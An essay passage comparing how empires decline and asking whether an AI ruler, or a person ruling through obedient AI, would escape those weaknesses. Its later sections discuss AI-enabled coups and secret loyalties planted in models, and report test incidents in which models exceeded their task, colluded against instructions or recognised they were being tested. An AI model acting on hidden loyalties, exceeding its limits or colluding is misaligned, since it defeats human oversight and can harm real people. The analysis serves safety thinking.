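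Lack of money explains these early retreats better than the later ones. France was growing quickly when it left Algeria, and the Soviet Union still had one of the world's largest armies when it broke up. UCL Press' *The colonial and postcolonial state* describes the economist Paul Baran's explanation from 1957. He argued that international companies no longer needed colonies, because they could do business with nationalist leaders, and a stubborn colonial government only turned people against the companies.

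Portugal stayed out of the Second World War and was among the poorest of the colonial powers, but it kept its African empire longer than Britain or France. From 1961 it fought rebels in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. In April 1974 army officers tired of these wars overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon, and by the end of 1975 all five of Portugal's African colonies were independent.

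## Is decline built in or accidental?

Portugal held land in Africa for more than five centuries and lost nearly all of it within two years. The empire may have fallen because it was old, or because some of its officers had lost patience with a war. Comparing many empires might settle the question in a way one case cannot, because if empires weaken with age, old ones should fall at a higher rate than young ones.

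### Does the risk of falling rise with age?

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, tested this in 2011 on 41 ancient empires from Taagepera's data. He found that their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution:

S(t) = exp(−t/T)

Here S(t) is the share of empires that last at least t years, and T is their average lifetime, about 220 years. The hazard rate is 1/T, about 0.45 per cent a year, and does not change with age, like the rate for Chinese emperors. About 10 per cent of empires should last more than 500 years, and 1 per cent more than 1,000.

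Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data, so it is easy to compare the formula with the empires themselves:

| Lasted at least | Formula predicts | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 26.0 | 27 |
| 200 years | 16.5 | 18 |
| 300 years | 10.5 | 10 |
| 500 years | 4.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 years | 0.4 | 1 |

The fit is close, but 41 cases are too few to rule out a moderate rise in risk with age. Taagepera also counts only the years when an empire was above half its peak size. This gives the Byzantine Empire just 350 years and leaves out its long period of weakness late in life, when the effects of ageing might show.

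Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied many more cases in *The vulnerability of aging states* and got a different result. They used one database of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and another of 291 polities. In both, the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then leveled off. A state that had lasted 600 years was in no more danger than one that had lasted 200, so a few survived for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, adds in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern in states held when they left out dynasties, which often end in family quarrels.

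*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025), a later study in the quantitative history journal *Cliodynamics*, supports Arbesman. It examined 168 empires, whose lifetimes averaged 298 years with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 310 years. The two figures are close, and in an exponential distribution they are equal. If empires wore out at a similar age, their lifetimes would cluster around the average and the standard deviation would be smaller. A formal test found no significant departure from the formula, although Ciliberti had taken T from the same data, which makes the test easier to pass. With T at 298 years, 19 per cent of empires should last more than 500 years and 3.5 per cent more than 1,000.

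### Which states count, and when they end

The studies disagree partly because their lists differ. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) leaves out thirty polities because their dates were uncertain or they might not have been states. Two of them, Venice and Elam (in Iran), are among the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's list. Leaving out long survivors makes old states look more vulnerable than they were.

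Short-lived states are also missing from the data. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) maps more than 1,600 polities but, with rare exceptions, includes only those that lasted at least fifty years. If the risk were constant and the average lifetime 220 years, about a fifth of all states would have ended before reaching fifty. Leaving them out makes young states look safer than they were. Every database probably has too few records of brief ancient kingdoms. That could explain part of the early rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found, but it could hardly explain a rise that continues for two centuries.

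The choice of dates matters as much. Kemp's dataset counts Rome's change from republic to empire as the end of a state, along with coups that put a new family on the Chinese throne. Ciliberti counts each Chinese dynasty separately but treats the Byzantine Empire as one state, although many families ruled it.

Kemp also believes that size makes states fragile. By his figures, quoted in the Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse*, the average state lasted 326 years and the largest ones only 155. Taagepera found no link between size and lifespan. Other writers disagree about the effect of age. Tony Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* concludes that most ancient civilisations survived their early centuries and then ended at similar ages. *Theories and Models* describes the essayist Nassim Taleb's opposite view, that human institutions become safer with every year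 they last.

### Why a constant risk does not prove bad luck

Suppose an empire has no rule of succession. A ruler dies every 22 years on average, and one death in ten starts a civil war that breaks the empire up. The empire's expected lifetime is 220 years, and its risk of collapse does not depend on its age. The cause is still structural, because the permanent lack of a succession rule allows a chance event, the ruler's death, to destroy the empire.

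An average can also hide ageing. If 60 of 100 fragile states and 20 of 100 sturdy ones fall in their first century, the overall risk is 40 per cent. Every surviving state might then weaken, so that the risk over the next century rises to 70 per cent for fragile states and 25 per cent for sturdy ones. Of the 40 remaining fragile states, 28 would fall, as would 20 of the 80 sturdy ones. That is 48 out of 120, or 40 per cent again. The overall risk stays the same, even though every survivor has weakened, because most of the fragile states have already fallen.

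The economist Noah Smith made a similar argument on his blog, Noahpinion (2014). A country's survival is evidence that it is sturdy, but its institutions may suit a world that has since changed. The Qing dynasty was very good at subduing southern China and the horse nomads of Central Asia, and much worse at dealing with industrial sea powers.

A risk of decline that rises over time would not prove internal decay either. The risk may rise because neighbours learn the leader's techniques over a century or two, as Gilpin expected.

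### Do empires shrink before they fall?

Ciliberti also measured territory by counting how many of today's countries each empire covered at each stage. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half, stayed at their largest size and then disappeared. Longer-lasting ones shrank during the last fifth of their existence. On average, an empire was still close to its usual size when it ended. Ciliberti infers that rare outside events, such as massive invasions or climate crises, destroyed most large empires. But a coup or a quarrel between heirs can also end an empire at full size.

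Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, argue that decline comes from within. In their model, an empire's yearly growth rate is

r(1 − exp(αt))

where t is the number of years since its peak and is negative before it. The term exp(αt) stands for the burden of administration, which they call the chronophage, or time-eater. It grows every year, so growth slows, stops at the peak and then turns into a faster and faster decline. For Britain they estimate α at about 7 per cent, which means that the burden doubled every ten years. The number of officers in Britain's colonial service grew at a similar rate, from roughly 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

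The curve fits all fourteen of their empires well, but the equation would make any empire decline, because the burden never stops growing. Before fitting the curve, they removed some abrupt losses of territory as probable quirks of record-keeping. One was the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 per cent of its area between 1820 and 1822, which was real, because Brazil declared independence in 1822. They also measured the burden differently in each case, using officials for Britain, government spending for Qing China and the square root of national output for Nazi Germany.

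### Theories of inner decay

The North African historian Ibn Khaldun gave the classic account of inner decay in his *Muqaddimah* of 1377. The hardship of desert life gives tribes strong solidarity, which he called *asabiyya*. A united tribe conquers a rich, settled state. The founder's sons remember hardship, but his grandsons know only luxury. The ruler begins to distrust his relatives, hires outsiders to protect him, and raises taxes to pay them until his subjects produce less. After three or four generations, or about 120 years, another tribe takes over. The Almoravids, who conquered Morocco in the eleventh century, fell to the Almohads in 1147, and the Almohads fell to the Marinids in 1269.

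The Ottomans are the best argument against Ibn Khaldun. They replaced tribal followers with slave soldiers in the fourteenth century, which he would have taken as a sign of decay, and then expanded for another two hundred years. Solidarity is also hard to measure except by whether a group wins.

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, puts more weight on population. Existential Crunch's *Mapping out collapse research* describes his "secular cycles", which begin with a population that has room to grow. Once growth makes land scarce, wages fall and rents rise. Landowners get richer and more numerous, but the number of high offices hardly changes. If 2,000 elite families compete for 1,000 posts and the number of families grows by 1 per cent a year, about 5,400 families will want those posts a century later. Some of the losers turn against the state, which is also short of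 money. Hong Xiuquan, for example, failed the Chinese civil service examinations four times before he led the Taiping rebellion.

James Bennett built this mechanism into a simulation of Europe, Asia and North Africa in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022). The first states took about 500 years to reach a crisis, but their successors took about 200 because they started with more people. About 30 per cent of states fell from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires all fell from within, because hardly any rival was strong enough to invade them. Bennett assumed that Turchin's mechanism applies to all farming states, so the simulation shows what would follow if Turchin were right.

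The main problem with Turchin's theory is that a state can survive such a crisis. France nearly broke apart in its religious wars between 1562 and 1598, but two generations later it was the strongest power in Europe. Historians can also rarely count how many people wanted high office in a given century.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp blames inequality for the decline of "Goliaths", his term for societies in which one group dominates the others through its ability to inflict violence. As Wismayer describes the argument in *Humanity's Endgame*, elites compete for status, take more and more from everyone else, and care more about keeping power than about solving problems. A drought or rebellion then destroys a state that might once have survived it. Kemp's examples go back to Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey that began about 9,000 years ago with houses of similar size. Inequality there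 later doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries after that the settlement was empty.

Kemp concedes that the first part of *Goliath's Curse* contains "a lot of educated guesswork", according to a reviewer quoted on Book Marks. A more serious problem is that nearly every large premodern state was very unequal, including those that lasted. Rising inequality before a collapse is good evidence only if inequality rose less often in states that survived, and nobody has the figures for most of those states.

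### Why the western Roman Empire fell

*Messy versus Tidy*, in the Dublin Review of Books, notes that Kemp belongs to the tradition of Edward Gibbon. In the eighteenth century, Gibbon called Rome's decline the natural and inevitable effect of its immoderate greatness. But the eastern half of the empire, which was equally part of that greatness, survived.

Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), argues that the western empire fell mainly because of outside pressure. In the 370s the Huns moved into the lands north of the Black Sea and drove Gothic groups to the Danube. The Goths crossed it and in 378 killed the eastern emperor Valens and destroyed much of his army. At the end of 406, Vandals, Alans and Suebi crossed the Rhine into Gaul. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and with it the richest provinces in the west. Each loss reduced the taxes that paid for soldiers, which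 made the next loss more likely. Heather points to archaeological surveys that found a prosperous countryside in most provinces in the fourth century. This is hard to reconcile with Tainter's view that the empire was already exhausted by its own costs.

Chance also seems to have mattered. In 468 the two halves of the empire sent a fleet of about 1,100 ships to retake Carthage. The wind turned in the Vandals' favour, and they sent burning ships into the anchored fleet. If the Romans had won, the western government would have recovered its best source of revenue.

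Yet Heather also thinks the Romans helped create their enemies. Many small Germanic tribes had merged into a few large confederations through centuries of trade, subsidies and war with Rome. On his account, Rome's dominance helped cause the invasions, even though they came from outside.

Bryan Ward-Perkins, whose *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* also appeared in 2005, agrees that invaders brought the west down. He disputes the view that Rome changed gradually and fairly peacefully, citing losses such as those in Britain, where potters stopped using the wheel for more than two centuries. He attributes the east's survival largely to luck and geography. The Goths and Huns could plunder the Balkans, but they could not easily cross the straits at Constantinople to reach Asia Minor, Syria and Egypt, where most eastern taxpayers lived. Persia also kept the peace for most of the fifth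 century. The west had no such barrier, and its generals kept fighting one another for the throne while the invaders moved through Gaul and Spain.

Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* (2017) gives nature a larger role. Harper argues that Rome expanded during an unusually warm, wet and stable period, then suffered epidemics starting in 165 and about 249. Drought on the steppe helped push the Huns west. In the sixth century, volcanic eruptions cooled the climate, and from 541 bubonic plague killed perhaps half the population. Harper considers this only partly bad luck, because Rome's crowded cities and busy trade routes spread disease.

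John Haldon and colleagues replied in 2018 that Harper had selected evidence to fit his story and treated uncertain estimates as firm. The next year Lee Mordechai and colleagues examined papyri, coins, inscriptions and pollen, and found little sign that the plague of 541 had killed so many people. The plague also arrived 65 years after the last western emperor lost his throne, so it can help explain only the east's later troubles. Tree rings do show drought in Central Asia in the fourth century, but no written source records why the Huns moved.

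The comparison between the empire's two halves counts against any theory that internal decay alone was enough to cause the fall. Rome's institutions may still have contributed, because an empire with fewer civil wars might have driven the invaders out, as Roman emperors had done in the third century.

### Why China reunited and Europe did not

Chinese rulers rebuilt their empire several times, but nobody rebuilt the western Roman Empire. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel estimates that Rome at its height governed at least three-quarters of all Europeans. No later state has kept anything close to that share.

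Scheidel's explanation begins with taxes. The Germanic kings who took over the western provinces supported their soldiers with land and gradually let the Roman land tax lapse, so later kings depended on lords who had their own income and troops. In northern China, rulers from the steppe kept counting and taxing households and conscripting soldiers from them. The Sui dynasty inherited that system and used it to conquer the south in 589. Scheidel also stresses that northern China, unlike most of western Europe, lies next to the steppe, whose horsemen pushed their neighbours to form large states and sometimes founded large states themselves.

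Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng developed the point about threats in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018). China faced one severe danger, from the north, while Europeans faced several smaller ones from different directions, such as Vikings, Magyars and Arab fleets. If an empire with 100 units of troops is only ever attacked from the north, it can put its capital there and meet the enemy with all 100. If attacks come from both ends at once, it has to split its army. Should each half lose 30 per cent on the march from a central capital, only 35 units would reach each end. Two separate states with 50 units each, one at each end, would do better. Ko and colleagues found that China had fewer rival regimes in periods when nomads attacked more often, as their argument predicts.

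The land may also have made a difference. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, including Koyama and Sng, simulated its effect in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). They divided the map into hexagonal cells, each of which starts as an independent state. Neighbouring states fight at random, those with more productive land are more likely to win, and winners absorb losers. Mountains, seas and harsh climates make conquest harder. In the simulation, China tended to unify while Europe stayed divided. Either mountains and seas or the location of good farmland was enough on its own to produce this result. *Spread of the cycles* likewise contrasts the large, fertile core of northern China with Europe's farmland, which natural barriers divide.

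Geography cannot explain the timing, because it hardly changed between 117, when Rome ruled the whole Mediterranean, and 500, when the western empire had fallen and China was divided. A geographic explanation also implies that China's unifiers will come from the north. Most did, but the founder of the Ming dynasty started in the south and drove the Mongols out of Beijing in 1368.

Accidents of inheritance mattered in Europe too. Charlemagne had reunited much of western Europe, and his empire stayed whole when he died in 814 because only one of his legitimate sons was still alive. Three of his grandsons fought over it and divided it in 843. A single grandson might have held it together for another generation, but without a regular land tax to pay officials and soldiers, he would still have had to rely on lords who could refuse to obey him.

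## Would an AI ruler be free of human weaknesses?

Charlemagne's empire broke up because he died and his grandsons would not share it. An AI system that ruled in its own right would have no family to inherit its power. A person who ruled through obedient AI might still have rival heirs, but would not need the lords on whom Charlemagne's heirs depended. Both kinds of ruler would escape some of the weaknesses of earlier rulers, though several of those weaknesses could return in another form.

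### How much difference would ending ageing make?

Anders Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. This estimate, which Forethought also cites, is the main evidence against Caplan's fear of a dictator who never ages. Sandberg fitted a statistical model to a database of political leaders to see how age affected their chance of losing power. A dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, falls as he gets rid of his competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because he ages. Dictators ruled for about twelve years on average, so without ageing they would rule for about sixteen. If the risk were the same every year, ageing would account for about a quarter of it.

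A few dictators might gain far more than this average. It would be four years if every dictator gained four, but also if one in fifty gained two hundred and the rest gained nothing. Nobody has ever ruled at the age of 150, so there is no data on how likely such a ruler would be to fall. Old age may also end more reigns in future than it did in the past. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

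A dictator's death rarely brings down his regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still intact a year later in 87 per cent of these cases, but in only 43 per cent of those where the dictator left in some other way. This comparison overstates the effect of how a dictator leaves, because rebels and invaders usually want to destroy the regime, and a dictator who dies in office has already shown that he can keep power. The figures also don't answer Caplan's argument, which was about regimes' goals. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao but changed course.

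A person who ruled through AI and stopped ageing could still die in an accident. If the chance of a fatal accident were one in a thousand each year, he would live for another thousand years on average. The crown-prince problem would get worse. Gordon Tullock argued that a young heir waits because he expects to inherit while he still has time to reign. The heir of a ruler who does not age may never inherit, so even a small chance of success might tempt him to revolt.

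The ruler could refuse to name an heir, but his AI systems would need instructions on whom to obey after his death. If he chose someone in advance, that person would gain by killing him. He could instead tell the systems to keep enforcing his wishes on their own, in which case an AI system would rule after he died.

An AI ruler would face a succession problem if it wanted to replace itself with a more capable model, because the new model might have different goals. AI companies already face a version of this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists as a limitation that models' tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make it harder to check a new model before trusting it.

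Small risks add up over many replacements. If each new model had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the original aims, the chance of those aims surviving a hundred replacements would be only about 37 per cent. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance, the aims would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving. An AI ruler with no rivals could avoid the risk by never building a successor.

### Soldiers who would not refuse

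In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many other people to cooperate, and that AI could end this dependence. They focus mainly on how a small group might take power, but rulers also need this cooperation to stay in power. The Soviet hardliners failed in August 1991 because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, which AI soldiers that obeyed only the plotters would have done.

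Davidson and colleagues worry most about three situations. A head of government or company might have AI systems built to obey him rather than the law. Someone might secretly train systems that seem to serve everyone but will side with him in a crisis. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup better than anyone else could.

Secret loyalties in AI systems would also threaten an established ruler. An Lushan commanded more than a third of the Tang dynasty's frontier troops when he rebelled against it, but an engineer who planted a hidden loyalty in the model that ran a whole army would command all of it. If that model helped to design its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. The ruler would have to trust his engineers, or trust other AI systems to check their work.

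A ruler who has replaced all his soldiers with AI also has no other force to use if the AI disobeys, and if he relies on a single model, he might have nobody to recruit. The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II, by contrast, could recruit gunners to shell the janissaries' barracks when the janissaries became a danger to the sultans.

### Do copies share a goal or only an origin?

An AI ruler could use copies of itself as its generals and governors. Whether this removes the principal-agent problem depends on what the AI wants. If it wants certain laws to stay in force, its copies will want the same thing and will not mind which of them is in charge. If it wants to be the ruler itself, each copy will want to take its place. This is why Finnveden and colleagues are wary of using copied human minds.

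Copies with the same goal may still disagree, since each learns different things. A copy that has run the army for ten years might judge a threat differently from one that has run hospitals for as long. Forethought suggests that one central authority should interpret the goal, and that the other systems should try to do what it wants. Otherwise the systems might come to interpret the goal so differently that they fought. But a single interpreter could go wrong, so there might have to be several, which would settle their differences before any system acted.

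From 293, the Roman emperor Diocletian shared power with three other emperors, each responsible for part of the frontier. This worked while he was in charge, but after he retired in 305 the others and their sons soon went to war. AI copies without personal ambition might do better, but they would still need a way to settle disputes when each was sure it understood the original goal.

Identical agents may also fail together. Take the earlier example of 25 commanders, each with a 1 per cent chance of revolting in a given year:

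| | At least one revolts | All 25 revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 independent commanders | About 22% | Practically never |
| 25 copies with the same hidden flaw | 1% | 1% |

The copies would revolt far less often than generals do, but loyal generals put down most revolts, and if the copies revolted, none would remain loyal to stop them. The chance of such a revolt over a century would be about 63 per cent. The ruler could reduce this danger by using several different designs, as engineers do with safety equipment. But systems with different designs are more likely to have different goals, so the ruler would face more frequent conflicts in return for a lower risk of disaster.

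Any human plotter may also inform on the rest. AI agents might trust one another more easily. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents acted together against their instructions during a test.

### How reliably do current systems obey?

Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* that its models were very unlikely to have undetected aims that conflicted severely with the company's in most situations. If they did have such aims, the company thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

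METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed these claims in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing.

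If METR is right that some AI systems are safe because of what they cannot do, that reassurance would not apply to a ruler's AI. An AI that could run an army and a police force would have to be far more capable than those systems.

Current systems also sometimes exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so that rate is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but noted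 more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and similar incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with these faults is more like a Soviet factory manager who would do almost anything to meet his target than an ambitious Roman general. Such officials seldom overthrow a ruler, but a million identical systems carrying out one badly worded order in the same way could do more damage in a day than a corrupt governor did in his career.

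### Could a ruler do without consent?

AI police and tax collectors could make it much cheaper to rule people who do not want to obey. France kept one soldier in Algeria for every 22 Muslims, and eventually decided that holding the country was not worth the cost. A government that could manufacture its soldiers might keep up that ratio indefinitely. In the example of the ten villages, refusing together was fairly safe because the ruler could punish only two, but it would protect nobody if he could punish all ten at once.

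Until AI can do every necessary job, though, a ruler will need some people, such as those who make chips and keep power stations running. There would be few of them, which makes them easier to watch and to pay well. But the Praetorian Guard was small too, and it could make emperors because it was stationed close to the emperor. A strike by a few thousand technicians might harm such a government more than a tax revolt in ten provinces harmed Rome.

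The AI systems themselves might refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them to reject any such request and to obey the law. If this worked, a would-be dictator would again need the cooperation of his soldiers, although they would be machines. He could still have the refusals removed if he gained control of the training, so Davidson and colleagues also want outsiders to inspect how companies and governments train and use their systems.

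An AI that ruled in its own right would not need human consent once it could do without human labour. But it would also lose a source of warnings. The British learned from the revolt of 1857 that annexing princely states was dangerous, and they stopped doing it. A government that nobody can resist may not find out that a policy is failing until it has done great damage.

### Would AI give a ruler better information?

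Dictators often know little about their own countries because people are afraid to tell them the truth. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could feed a ruler's own errors back to him, even though it might seem to let him find out what his subjects think without holding elections or allowing a free press.

Part of the trouble is that officials supply the data. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials bypassed the system, punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over. Xi Jinping had called his campaign against rural poverty a victory for big data and AI, but some officials met their targets by moving villagers into city apartments, where they became poor again.

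Even accurate data can mislead if a government's past decisions produced it. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of dissidents, but the police start with 60 officers in the first and 40 in the second. If each officer makes two arrests a year, the first district has 120 arrests and the second has 80. A system that assigns officers in proportion to past arrests will send 60 and 40 again. The ruler will keep believing that the first district is 50% more disloyal than the second, and each year's figures will appear to confirm it. In a democracy, people in the first district could protest or go to court, but under a dictator they might be arrested for complaining, which would raise the district's arrest count further.

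Farrell and colleagues were writing about systems that find statistical patterns, but AI can now do much more. An AI auditor could compare a magistrate's tax returns with satellite pictures of the fields in his county. It would have no family to enrich and no fear of execution, so it might have told the Qing emperors how much their officials were stealing, or Saddam Hussein that his army was not ready. Such auditors would remove one of the main reasons rulers have been badly informed.

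But a ruler who can retrain his systems may be tempted to do so whenever they report bad news. If he does, he will end up with systems that report only good news. His subjects will also learn to hide what they think from machines, as they did from informers. An AI ruler that valued accuracy could resist the temptation to retrain its systems this way, but it might be prone to the motivated reasoning that Anthropic found in its models. It could have many copies of itself check its conclusions, but they would probably all miss a mistake that came from their shared training.

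However, rulers who get bad information do not always lose power. Between 1959 and 1961, tens of millions of Chinese people starved, partly because officials overstated harvests and the government took grain based on those reports. Mao lost some influence for a few years, but he died in office. Saddam did lose power, but he also faced an American invasion.

### Can aims stay fixed while a ruler learns?

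The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone will keep a society's values fixed for very long. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he has argued that values have drifted throughout history and that the values of AI descendants would drift too, unless some authority controlled nearly everything that shapes what they want. He also compares governments with old computer programs. Programmers keep adding parts that depend on one another, until almost any change breaks something and it is easier to start again. Hanson thinks large institutions grow rigid in much the same way, and that a world government might too.

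Finnveden and colleagues argue that hunger, ageing and pressure from others can change people's aims, probably because such changes helped our ancestors survive. The designers of an AI system would not need to copy these tendencies.

Learning is harder to rule out as a cause of changing goals. If an AI ruler's goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as they seem to be in people, a new fact or skill might alter them. The meaning of a goal can also shift. Suppose the founders ordered that every person should have one vote, and a century later somebody finds a way to copy human minds. If a man makes a million copies of himself, the AI has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. The founders never considered the question, and either answer could fit their words.

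Besides comparing fresh copies, Forethought proposes to detect drift by giving an earlier version of the system an honest summary of what the current version wants and seeing whether it objects. This test cannot always distinguish drift from learning. A doctor from 1700 would probably be horrified to hear that his successors deliberately infected children with cowpox, even though he shared their wish to keep the children alive. An earlier version of an AI ruler might likewise object to a sensible policy because it didn't know the evidence for it. The current version could explain the evidence, but the more the earlier version learned, the less useful it would be as an independent check.

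Resetting systems to an earlier state also only partly answers Hanson's worry about rigidity. A fresh copy would not be rigid itself, but it would inherit centuries of laws, machines and software that other copies had built to fit together. But old programs disappear because somebody writes a better one, so a rigid government with no competitors might govern badly for a very long time without falling, much as Joel Mokyr's isolated economy stagnates with nothing to dislodge its rulers.

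A person who ruled through AI would have to decide whether his systems should obey him or pursue the aims he started with. Constantine, for example, became a Christian several years into his reign. If he had ruled through an army of obedient machines, the regime's aims would have changed with his. Machines built to enforce his original aims would have had to stop him, and he would no longer have been the ruler.

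## Would an AI ruler still face rivals, costs and shocks?

An AI ruler whose soldiers always obeyed and whose aims never changed could still fall behind a neighbour that grew faster, or lose to several neighbours that allied against it. In the past, powers that lagged behind often caught up by copying the leading power. Some researchers think AI could let the leading power widen its lead instead.

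### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, and they produce more output to spend. Davidson expects this loop to make growth faster as an economy gets larger, and illustrates it with an equation:

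Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with 60 and everyone else with 40, and k is 0.001, so that they first grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year:

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
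|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later, the leader's output becomes infinite in the equation, so real growth would have to slow before then. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, which makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it, so a leader needs more than half of world output to pull ahead. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's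 would take the United States to about 70 per cent of the total. The comparison may overstate how far the United States could rise, because Britain started so small that it still produced less than a tenth of world output in 1870.

The leader would also have to do without foreign suppliers, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. If output doubled every year, the leader would recover that loss in about 19 months.

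Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can train their models on the answers of a better one, take apart a robot they have bought, or hack the company that designed it. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad. German factories, for example, might build new kinds of robots with instructions from American AI, which would leave the robots and factories in Germany. Blocking all this would take a large, well-coordinated effort and make the leader poorer for a while. Davidson thinks an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is most likely to attempt it. A small group that had seized power might also do so, because it could use obedient AI to control the whole economy and forbid such sales.

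The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI will separate some economies from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did, and sets a goal of "global dominance through technology exports". Exports earn money and make customers dependent, but they also let other countries study the technology.

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay together. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a single government would face less of this risk, since it could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

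A company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. Davidson puts the world's productive capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of it and doubled that amount every month would pass the rest of the world in nine months. But he expects that soon after AI can do all human work, doubling will take about a year. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, and its rivals would probably have similar AI long before then.

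### When a lead feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Sytsma (2026) modelled a contest between a leading and a following bloc. He calls an economic advantage decisive when the lead reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance without a large outside shock. His model tracks how good each bloc's AI is, how widely each uses it, and how much hardware each has to run it. Some versions also track other capital, which adjusts slowly.

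When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has faded, the model comes down to two equations:

yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − bz

Here x is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, and z is its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both measured in logarithms. β measures how strongly the leader learns from using AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. Copying and similar forces close the gaps at rates a and b. If a and b are positive, the lead widens when βρ exceeds ab.

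Suppose a and b are both 0.2, and the leader starts about 10 per cent ahead in both quality and use, which makes it 22 per cent richer. After twenty years, the leader is less than 3 per cent richer if β and ρ are both 0.1, but more than four times as rich if they are both 0.3.

A shortage of chips slows the leader but can also protect its lead. A richer country can buy more hardware, use more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. If the leader were a hundred times as rich as the follower and spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

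In the model, a leader becomes dominant fastest by using AI to improve AI. If the leader's better AI speeds up its research more than copying helps the follower, the quality gap widens by itself, and *a* becomes negative.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over twenty simulated years, drawing most of its numbers at random from wide ranges. The table averages his runs with fast and slow investment:

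| Leader's head start | Lead closes | Lead widens, but less than 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start made extreme leads more common but hardly changed how often the lead closed.

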